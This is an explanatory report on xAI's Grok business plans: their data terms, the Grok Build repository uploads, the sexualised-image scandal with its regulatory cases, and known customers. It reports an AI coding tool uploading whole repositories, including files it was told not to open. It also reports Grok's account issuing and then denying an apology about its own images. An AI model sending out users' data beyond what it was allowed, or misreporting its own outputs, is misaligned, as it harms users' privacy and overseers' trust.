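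A company that says it complies with GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or CCPA, California's privacy law, is giving its own opinion that it meets its legal duties, and a regulator or court may disagree. Compliance also depends on the customer, which needs a legal basis under GDPR for giving people's data to Grok. xAI says in the addendum that it isn't responsible for checking whether the customer has one. xAI offers some help, at an hourly rate, with the formal risk assessments that GDPR can require.

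xAI publishes none of the audit evidence, and even customers who sign a confidentiality agreement may get only a summary of some reports. xAI does promise to tell customers about a breach of personal data within 48 hours of learning of it, where feasible. A buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report and check the period, the products covered and any failures the auditor found.

### The Grok Build uploads

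On 12 July 2026, a security researcher who publishes as cereblab reported that Grok Build was sending developers' entire repositories to xAI. A repository contains a software project and its earlier versions, so if a developer saves a password in a file and later deletes it, the password is still in the repository.

Cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, which developers run from the command line. In one test, the researcher told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. It still uploaded the whole repository, including keys that had been deleted months earlier, according to the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS (*Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消*, 2026). The same thing happened with a second repository.

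The most quoted figures come from a test on a 12-gigabyte repository, in which Grok Build exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model but sent 5.1 gigabytes through a separate channel to Google Cloud storage run by xAI. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes how cereblab intercepted one upload, rebuilt the repository from it and recovered a file that Grok Build had been told not to open. This is strong evidence because it shows what left the computer, without relying on anyone's account of what the software was meant to do.

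The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that the tool uploaded about 27,800 times as much data as the task needed, while Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gave a figure of about 26,000. Both figures come from the same test and differ because there are two ways of counting a gigabyte. The Next Web noted that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code.

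The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) that turning off "improve the model" didn't stop the uploads. Cereblab found no such uploads by rival coding tools. Other users then checked their own machines. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, the programmer Willison (2026) quotes one who had started Grok Build in their home folder and reported that it uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything".

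#### xAI's reply

The uploads stopped shortly after the report appeared, without anyone installing an update. Cereblab traced this to a setting on xAI's servers that turned off repository uploads for everyone.

xAI responded in public on Monday 13 July. It said that "no trace and code data is ever retained" for teams with ZDR, and that the same applied to anyone who used Grok Build with an API key. Everyone else could type the command "/privacy", which would stop xAI keeping their data and delete what it already had. Musk went further the same day and promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In another post, he asked users to go on sharing some data because it helped with debugging.

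Cereblab objected that "/privacy" controlled what xAI kept, not what Grok Build sent, so it wasn't the fix. The researcher also thought developers shouldn't have to opt out to keep their code off somebody else's servers.

xAI's statement about ZDR had the same weakness. A company can truthfully say that it retains nothing while its software sends it an entire repository, provided that it deletes the copy. Customers had reason to care about the sending too, because many had told their own clients that source code would stay on their machines.

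Within days, xAI published Grok Build's source code under an open licence. Willison (2026) found remnants of the upload function in the code, but they now seemed only to return an error. 虎嗅网 warned that xAI could in theory turn uploads back on without a software update. This was a fair concern about version 0.2.93, where a server setting controlled uploads, but if the function now only returns an error, restoring uploads would presumably require new code.

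#### What nobody established

Axios listed the main unanswered questions: how many people the uploads affected, which versions made them, how long xAI stored the data, whether anyone looked at it, and how a customer could confirm the deletion. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded the code. No public evidence shows whether xAI trained on any of it. Deleting the copies couldn't make an exposed password safe again, so Axios advised developers to replace any keys and passwords in their repositories.

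It isn't known whether the uploads affected companies on Grok Business or Enterprise. Cereblab used "a normal consumer login", according to the report as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. But xAI had included the command-line version of Grok Build in both plans by June, and its reassurance covered only teams with ZDR and people using API keys. A developer who signed in with an ordinary Business seat was in neither group, so her code may well have gone to xAI, though nobody has published a test with such an account. A company in this position would be safest treating any password in those repositories as exposed.

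The incident reveals little about the chatbot. Grok on the web receives what an employee types, attaches or makes available through a connector, while Grok Build runs on the employee's computer and can read the files there. Cereblab's tests showed nothing about how xAI stores chats or whether it trains models on them. They did show that one of xAI's privacy settings didn't do what a reasonable user would expect, which is a good reason for a company to monitor the network traffic of any xAI software it installs. In the September addendum, xAI says it collects "only the information necessary to provide services", a standard the July uploads would have fallen far short of.

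The open web apps that the security firm Claroc reported in November were a separate leak. They were built with the tool on grok.com that is also called Grok Build. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that many were harmless, but one contained a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care.

Some of the exposed information belonged to xAI itself. *Grok-Apps offen* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports 24 apps by staff of xAI and X, including a confidential plan for new employees. xAI took those apps offline but left other people's exposed apps up. The cause was the default sharing setting, which xAI had chosen, though *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) calls it a flaw. Users had left that setting unchanged, so the apps showed their data to strangers. This differs from the July uploads, which sent data to xAI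 without users' knowledge.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's training promise is similar to xAI's but more modestly worded. *Data governance and compliance* (2025) says the company doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business or Enterprise "by default". OpenAI is much clearer about saved chats, which it keeps until the user deletes them. Enterprise customers can set a shorter period for the whole workspace, with a minimum of 90 days.

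In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping conversations with its Fable 5 model for 30 days, even for companies whose contracts provided for zero retention. It wanted to detect attacks that show up only across many requests, such as one person rewording a forbidden question hundreds of times. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model as a result. Anthropic then let eligible companies use the model without retention while it prepared a system to store the 30 days of data on servers the customer chose.

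As written, xAI's zero data retention (ZDR) terms are stricter than Anthropic's June rule, because they don't let xAI keep logs even for safety. But they cover much less of an office's work, because staff who use the chatbot don't get ZDR.

A promise not to train on customers' chats doesn't stop a court from ordering an AI provider to keep them. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero data retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never kept their data. xAI's contract also lets it keep chats for longer when the law requires it, so a company that has set a 30-day limit in Grok could still find its conversations in a court file years later.

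## How did the Grok image scandal affect the business plans?

In late 2025, anyone could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Users had it sexualise pictures of real women, and of some children, without their consent. The resulting scandal surrounded the launch of the business plans but had nothing to do with customers' data.

VentureBeat traced the first sexualized Grok images to May 2025, when only a small number of people were making them. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch of the feature behind the later surge to 29 December, the day before xAI announced the business plans. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Interest in the feature soared that day, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok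 A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women in the images were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others were ordinary users of X.

Grok's account then posted contradictory statements. On 1 January it posted an apology for an image of two underage girls in sexualised clothing and admitted that the image might have broken US law. Within hours, a second post withdrew the apology and denied that any such image had existed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the account was again admitting to "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes these posts itself, so they are poor evidence of what xAI knew. But xAI offered the press little else, and VentureBeat got no reply about the scandal before it published.

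### How many images were there?

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok generated over about 11 days from 29 December. Using AI tools and manual review, CCDH classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share comes to about three million.

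CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including ordinary swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had agreed to the picture. Its estimate of three million sexualised images is therefore not an estimate of the number of victims.

The figure for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages add further uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, which CCDH's method can't support. On 15 January, 29 percent of the images of children that CCDH had identified were still on X.

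Two other counts make the overall picture more credible:

- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. They checked a selection by hand and estimated conservatively that 41 percent were sexualised images of women. That makes 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days. In the nine days before that, Grok had posted only 311,762 images of any kind.
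- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images, most of them from the last week of December. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53 percent, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

Multiplying the two AI Forensics percentages gives about 43 percent, close to the newspaper's 41 percent. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and children.

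### What X changed, and what still worked

As a first step, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. But paying users could still have Grok undress people, as Futurism noted in its timeline of the scandal. Anyone could still make explicit images for free on Grok's own website.

On 14 January X announced a second restriction, under which Grok's account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The ban covered everyone, "including paid subscribers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

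A week later, Conger and colleagues reported that under the ban, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where users could keep making sexual images in private.

Later reports suggest that the problem shrank but didn't go away. In March xAI limited its image generator on the website and app to paying subscribers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users told it that the people in them hadn't consented. The article doesn't date the Reuters tests,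 so they may have been run much earlier in the year.

These findings matter to business customers because their staff use Grok mainly on grok.com and in the phone apps, which the January ban did not cover.

### Where the official cases stand

By early December 2026, neither the British media regulator nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law.

#### United Kingdom

The regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It welcomed X's new restrictions on 15 January but kept the case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that since 14 October the case has focused on whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. For now, Ofcom has dropped its assessment of X's duties to children, after X fixed a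 fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. The fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the rules, it will issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

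Ofcom has weaker powers over Grok outside X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts action against standalone chatbots. The British case is therefore about Grok on X, and a decision against X wouldn't directly cover the website where most business customers use Grok.

#### European Union

The European Commission announced a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X did this before adding Grok's functions, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special report first. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives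 Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

The case was still undecided when Vergnolle published her article on 3 December. She had read X's three annual risk reports under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025, which is sometimes confused with this case, came from an investigation that began in 2023, as Bitdefender explains.

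French prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation. They searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he didn't attend. They said his absence wouldn't stop the investigation.

The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The ban began to apply in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones.

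#### United States

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded safeguards. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states argue that deliberate choices in building Grok led to the spread of child sexual abuse material and other intimate images on the companies' platforms (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

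Oregon is suing under its consumer protection law and wants the court to stop what it calls "unconscionable tactics". Focal News' *Oregon AG Sues Musk's X and xAI Over Grok's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the defendants are X and xAI, under its current name. xAI is the company that business customers sign their contracts with. Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that the company says it condemns such content and will pursue "bad actors". The Oregon and Virginia lawsuits were less than two weeks old in early December.

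xAI also faces private lawsuits. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company over images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them.

#### Asia

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines lifted its block after five days and Malaysia on 23 January, both after X or xAI had promised or made safety changes. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February.

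India sent X a formal notice for failing in its duties and demanded that it stop the spread of explicit AI content, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. On 9 January, Japan asked X to make improvements, but the country's AI law contains no penalties.

Canada reached a finding before Britain or the EU. Its Privacy Commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

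### Could employees make images on a business plan?

By June 2026, business customers could generate images with Grok because the $30 seat included Imagine. It is less clear whether they could at launch, when coverage of the business plans focused on text, document search and administration.

It is also unclear whether an administrator can turn off image generation for a team, or whether business seats block the requests that X banned in January. xAI's restrictions on connectors and Grok Bot don't resolve this, because image generation is part of Imagine, a separate feature. Before assigning seats, a company that doesn't need image generation should ask xAI to show that it can be turned off.

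If an employee uses a company seat to make a sexualised picture of a colleague, the company is liable under xAI's terms. The colleague would probably complain to the employer first, but the employer might not be able to see the chat in which the picture was made. In Britain the employee might also have committed a crime. The government announced during the scandal that it was bringing into force a law against creating such images.

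People can misuse other image tools in similar ways, so an employer needs a rule against it whichever assistant it buys. The scandal also provided evidence that Grok's safeguards had failed on a very large scale.

### Were the business plans a separate product?

The strongest argument for treating the business products separately from the scandal concerns data. The images came from a public account that anyone on X could use, whereas a business customer has its own workspace, permissions and contract. The scandal did not expose any company's files, and Enterprise Vault was supposed to keep a customer's content on separate systems. Techzine considered the affair "relatively far removed" from business use, which it expected to consist mainly of generating text. VentureBeat also thought the chatbot on X appeared to be a totally separate product.

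But the separation covers only customers' data. xAI trains the models for both groups and decides which requests they refuse. Musk had promoted Grok as less censored than its rivals, and Techzine pointed out that a "lack of censorship" can mean a lack of guardrails in the workplace. An employer that bought Grok to draft letters would still want it to refuse a request for a degrading joke about a customer.

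Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI was preparing to sell Grok to companies while very few people worked on its most serious risks. Vergnolle also rejects the idea that X could treat Grok as separate, because she found that each of its three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system that X should have assessed. Her conclusion concerns X's duties under EU law, so it doesn't settle whether the business version is separate. The Commission may have to decide how far a company can divide one chatbot into several services for legal purposes.

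The association could also hurt a buyer even if its own version of Grok worked perfectly. VentureBeat expected this to be a particular problem in finance, healthcare and education. EMARKETER's *Grok Business launches enterprise subscriptions amid deepfake controversy* suggested that the reputational risk might outweigh Grok's technical appeal. It expected OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit by promoting their own safety records. It also thought xAI's plans could be good value for small and medium-sized firms.

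The scandal matters more to organizations whose use of Grok is visible to outsiders. An engineering firm whose staff use it to search old project files has little to explain to anyone else. A school that gives Grok to its teachers will have to answer parents who remember the pictures of children, and telling them about encryption keys won't help much. A retailer that names Grok on its customer service page publicly links itself to the brand.

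The blocks in Asia exposed customers to a more practical risk, losing access to Grok. If the blocks covered grok.com and made no exception for companies, a firm in Jakarta with Business seats would have lost its assistant for about three weeks because of what other people were doing on X. Data isolation doesn't protect against this. A company that depends on Grok in several countries should know what its staff would use instead if one of those countries blocked it again.

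### Did customers stay away?

There is little direct evidence of whether the scandal affected sales. VentureBeat, Techzine and EMARKETER all wrote that it might hurt them, but none named a company or public body that had delayed, refused or cancelled a purchase as a result. Their articles appeared around the time of the launch, before most large organisations could have finished considering the product. Techzine and EMARKETER both drew on VentureBeat's report.

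The scandal may have harmed xAI's business plans even if no company is known to have rejected Grok over it. Companies seldom announce that they have rejected a supplier, and many would have ruled out Grok before speaking to xAI's sales team. Public bodies record more of their decisions, so their tender documents and committee minutes would be a better place to look for a stated reason.

The scandal may have brought more people to Grok for a while. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he didn't mention the images. But he was describing use of a social network, which doesn't show whether companies were more willing to buy Grok seats for their staff.

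Sales figures alone couldn't show the scandal's effect, because xAI had no business plans before it and so no earlier sales for comparison. Weak sales in January could have been due to the images, the $30 price or many companies already having an assistant.

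## Which companies and governments have bought Grok?

Very few of Grok's known customers have said that they pay for Grok Business or Grok Enterprise seats. Some were testing it, others paid xAI to build something with its models, and several got Grok on terms that are little evidence of what they thought of it.

### A small sales team and a few tests

xAI had hardly any experience of selling to large companies when it announced the plans. The Information reported that xAI had spent about six months building a sales group for businesses, which had grown to just over a dozen people. The story dates from around the middle of December 2025, judging by its place in The Information's list of the reporter's work, so it describes the sales force that xAI had about two weeks before the launch.

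The group had signed well-known clients, including the bank Morgan Stanley and the data analysis software company Palantir. But two people who had worked for xAI said the big clients were generally running small tests. Each test brought in between hundreds of thousands and a few million dollars. The tests began before Grok Business existed, so they weren't purchases of its $30 seats. They could have involved a chatbot for staff, the API or both.

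Keegan, in *Corporate sales aren't going well for xAI's Grok*, a summary of the same story, wrote that corporate sales were going badly except at businesses with ties to Musk. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, wrote that for much of xAI's first three years its customers were mainly other Musk companies and government agencies. One of xAI's jobs was to help automate customer service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Since xAI and SpaceX merged in February 2026, a sale like that only moves money within SpaceX.

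### Engineers at Shift4

By March 2026, xAI was sending engineers to work in the offices of companies it hoped to win from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *xAI Sends Engineers to Client Sites to Win Business from OpenAI* (2026) named one success, the payments company Shift4. Shift4's chief executive, Taylor Lauber, said the company planned to phase out ChatGPT in favour of Grok but would keep Anthropic's Claude for coding.

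The xAI team had started work at Shift4 in late 2025. According to Techzine, the engineers looked for better ways to tell how satisfied Shift4's customers were and why some left. This led to a multimillion-dollar contract, under which Shift4 uses Grok daily to analyse customers' opinions. Lauber had already mentioned the partnership to investors on 26 February. Payments Dive quotes him describing "predictive models that analyze personal signals to prevent churn before it happens" (churn is the loss of existing customers). Shift4 also wanted fewer shoppers to abandon their online baskets before paying.

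The deal therefore seems to combine chat seats for employees, which would replace ChatGPT, with custom predictive models, which would probably use the API. At $30 a month each, seats for 1,000 employees would cost $360,000 a year, so much of a contract this size probably pays for the custom work. The deal didn't include coding tools, and xAI didn't yet own Cursor.

Lauber said the "social signals" xAI could gather from X made the company unique. Rivals can't easily get the same data, because xAI owns X. But these signals matter most to a business that wants to know what people are saying about it in public, and much less to an engineering firm that needs to search its own drawings.

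Shift4 is also connected to Musk through its founder, Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally. Isaacman now runs NASA, which depends on SpaceX to carry its astronauts. Shift4 tried the product on a real problem before it signed, and its chief executive gave a commercial reason for choosing it, so the contract wasn't necessarily a favour. But the deal is weak evidence that xAI can win over a company with no such connection, and in March Shift4 was still only planning to move away from ChatGPT.

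### The banks that worked on SpaceX's listing

On 3 April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Musk was requiring advisers on SpaceX's stock-market listing to buy Grok subscriptions. The demand covered law firms and auditors as well as banks, according to TechSpot. The newspaper had four sources, all unnamed. Three of them said that some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok and had begun integrating it into their IT systems. Mishra, who covered the story for Reuters the same day, specified that the sums were per year. The banks were also under pressure to advertise on X, as MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs* reported. (The headline is wrong about who had to buy. The demand was for advisers, not investors.)

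Musk and SpaceX didn't respond to Reuters. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America declined to comment, and Morgan Stanley didn't reply immediately. These five were the lead banks on the listing, but that alone doesn't show that all of them are Grok customers. The sources did not publicly identify which banks had agreed to buy Grok.

It is also unknown whether the banks bought seats, API use or both. Connecting Grok to their own systems suggests that they wanted more than a chatbot in a browser. At $30 a month each, $20 million a year would pay for about 55,000 seats.

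These banks had a reason to buy Grok besides the value of the software, because they could earn fees from SpaceX's listing. Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Wants a Piece of the SpaceX IPO Action?* (2026) put the fees available to Wall Street at more than $500 million. A bank that expected to earn $100 million of that could spend $20 million on Grok, never use it and still come out far ahead. A commentator quoted by Moneywise made a similar calculation and added that large contracts send a strong signal to investors. If the banks bought Grok for this reason, they were helping to create the sales figures that made SpaceX's shares easier to sell.

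This doesn't show that bank employees dislike Grok or don't use it, and some may have found it useful. Now that the listing is over, renewals will be better evidence of whether the banks value Grok than the original purchases were. If the subscriptions began in April and run for a year, they will come up for renewal in spring 2027. Even then, a bank may renew because it hopes to work on SpaceX's next share sale.

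Morgan Stanley was testing Grok months before the newspaper reported Musk's demand, so it had apparently shown some interest of its own. If it now has a much larger contract, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the tests and how much from the listing.

### Grok for 42 cents

The US government could get Grok before companies could buy seats. In July 2025 the Defense Department chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI workflows for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI's $200 million contract was large for a young AI company, but small beside the more than $38 billion in government contracts that Fortune (2025) counted across all of Musk's companies. The contract paid for development work, so its value doesn't show how many people use Grok.

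Civilian agencies got a much cheaper offer on 25 September 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, agreed a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months. The offer included Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, along with training and help from xAI's engineers (GSA, 2025). Agencies can also pay to upgrade to Grok enterprise subscriptions, which have higher usage limits and follow the government's security standards.

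An agency risks almost no money by signing up at 42 cents, so signing up is very weak evidence of demand. xAI's competitors offered similar prices. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the government's use of AI at the Brookings Institution, told Reuters that the companies' aim was to get federal employees used to the tools until they couldn't imagine working without them, at which point the suppliers could charge more.

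### Three out of more than 400

By May 2026 the offer had done little to increase government use of Grok. According to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), the government's AI inventory for 2025 contained more than 400 examples with a named supplier, and only three involved xAI or Grok. OpenAI's models were the basis for 234, while 33 used Google's products and 26 used Claude.

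The Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services used Grok for simple jobs, such as first drafts of documents and social media posts. A separate part of the inventory, covering more ambitious projects with fewer users, mentioned Grok three more times, all for limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. OpenAI and Microsoft had 140 entries in that part.

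These figures have several weaknesses. Many agencies left the supplier's name blank, and they didn't all agree on what counted as a use of AI. An entry can represent five people or five thousand. OpenAI's total also includes Microsoft Copilot, which agencies may have chosen because they already had Microsoft's office software. Grok was also at a disadvantage because the 42-cent offer began with only about three months of 2025 left. Still, dozens of Grok projects would have to be missing from the count for Grok to match Claude.

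The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring Grok's application for FedRAMP High, a security approval for sensitive government work, but three of its IT staff told Reuters they didn't know of anyone there using Grok. In April xAI lost a bid to build a Grok product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the bid told Reuters that the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions.

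The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, where Grok's prospects were better. In May xAI became one of seven companies to deploy AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. But a Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff preferred other tools, and that people at the research agency DARPA generally didn't use Grok. This is one person's view, and DARPA's many engineers may be unusually demanding.

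### Grok on GenAI.mil

The largest change since Reuters' article came on 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its website for AI tools. Until then the site had offered only Google's Gemini. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the site, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

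Grok took a long time to reach the Pentagon. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Pentagon would add it early the next year. Before it went live, Grok cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive information that isn't classified. That clearance covers the government's version, so a company on Grok Business can't assume that its workspace meets the same standard.

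In its announcement, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, named the chatbot "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for military and government customers. The Pentagon did not buy three million Grok Business seats.

The number of people who can open Grok is also a poor measure of how many use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, correctly gives 3 million as the number with access. But GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in early July, before Grok was available there, as Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Those users already knew Gemini and can now choose from three assistants at no cost to themselves, so a breakdown of use by model would be one of the fairest comparisons available. The Pentagon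 hasn't announced how many people have tried Grok or used it again.

The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, a rival to Grok, but it and Anthropic could not agree on the contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any use it considered lawful. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and told staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were illegal. If Claude joins the site, Grok will compete with the tool that Reuters' source said DARPA preferred for coding, writing and research.

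### Thousands of organisations on Grok Bot

xAI's own claims about business customers became much bigger after it released Grok Bot. When it opened Grok Bot to Enterprise customers in September 2026, SpaceXAI announced that thousands of organisations had already adopted it. The company named Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers, the server manufacturer Supermicro, and ServiceTitan, which sells software to plumbers, electricians and other trades. It said these teams used Grok Bot every day and that the heaviest use was outside engineering, in work such as sales and recruitment.

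These are customers for agents, and they may not have bought Grok chat seats. Some Cursor plans included Grok Bot from the start, so a software firm that had paid for Cursor long before SpaceX bought it could try Grok Bot without having chosen Grok. xAI didn't say how many of the thousands came this way, or whether it counted an organisation once a single employee had created a Bot.

The same announcement offered Enterprise customers of Grok and Cursor two free weeks and let them invite their whole organisation, including people without a seat. Such promotions are normal for new software, but this one makes September's usage a poor guide to what companies will pay for.

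In October SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told investors that Grok Bot had more than 800,000 weekly paid users, twice as many as a month earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story. Some of these users pay for their own subscriptions, so the total isn't the number of employees with company seats.

xAI's most detailed account of Grok Bot at work is about xAI itself. SpaceXSI (2026) describes using it to run customer support after the merger with Cursor. The number of support requests rose by 175 percent, and the company says it hired nobody new, although it might otherwise have taken on 200 people. With some adjustments, it could resolve requests for as little as 20 to 30 cents each, compared with the $1 to $4 that it says other AI support tools charge. The company at first let the Bot write only internal notes, and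 a person had to approve every change, which is sensible advice for any customer. But few customers can call on the product's own engineers when something goes wrong, and the 200 jobs are an estimate by the seller.

### The Partner Network

On 22 October xAI opened a programme for firms that sell or extend Grok. More than 130 companies had taken part in an early version, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026). xAI divides the partners into two groups. Transformation Partners are mostly consultants who install Grok for customers, and xAI has trained engineers at more than 30 organisations for this work. Marketplace Partners connect their own software to Grok.

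凤凰网科技 lists Nvidia, the investment firm Apollo, the data companies Snowflake and Databricks, and the consultancies Bain and Booz Allen Hamilton among the members. A company can join without buying Grok for its own staff. A consultancy may hope to earn fees from installing Grok, and a software company may join because some of its users have asked for a connection. xAI says that its partners are helping customers "from startups to Fortune 20 companies", but it doesn't name the Fortune 20 companies or say what they bought.

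The programme does address a real gap. Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?* points out that SpaceX sold rockets to a handful of governments, whereas selling software to big companies takes account managers, engineers and resellers. Forrester advised using other firms' salespeople. Consultancies such as Bain already know more of the executives who approve these purchases than a dozen salespeople could ever have reached.

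Much of the network seems to have come from Cursor. Scott Blahauvietz of Ahead, a technology supplier in Chicago, said Ahead was in the programme because it had been a Cursor partner, and didn't think SpaceX's AI business had a very mature programme before the purchase (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*). The executive who appears to run the new programme did a similar job at Cursor. Partners' customers may therefore be buying the coding tool, so a rise in their number wouldn't necessarily mean more office staff are chatting with Grok.

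Kovar also spoke to Kelly Yeh, president of Phalanx Technology Group, a Virginia supplier that hadn't joined yet. Yeh planned to look into joining because some clients don't want to deal with Anthropic, Microsoft or Google. Phalanx mainly sells Microsoft products, and Yeh expected to keep recommending Copilot to many clients. Yeh said every client asks how to stop private data leaking out. Phalanx's attitude is probably common among partners, because joining costs little while nobody knows which AI supplier will win.

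### What would count as independent confirmation?

A firm called zeb described itself in October as a launch partner in the new network, but EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) noted that xAI's launch page didn't list it. The page named only selected partners, so zeb may well be a member, but the page doesn't confirm it.

The known deals rest on very different kinds of evidence.

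| Customer | What it got | Who has said so | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley and Palantir | Small paid tests | Two people who had worked for xAI | The tests came before the business plans |
| Shift4 | A replacement for ChatGPT, and customer analysis | Shift4's chief executive | The founder is a Musk ally |
| Banks on the SpaceX listing | Subscriptions of an unknown kind | Unnamed sources | They had to buy to work on the listing |
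| Civilian federal agencies | Simple chat tasks and a few pilots | The government's AI inventory | Each agency paid 42 cents |
| Defense Department | A chatbot on GenAI.mil | The department | It has published access, not use |
| Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan | Grok Bot | xAI | Adoption may have come through Cursor |

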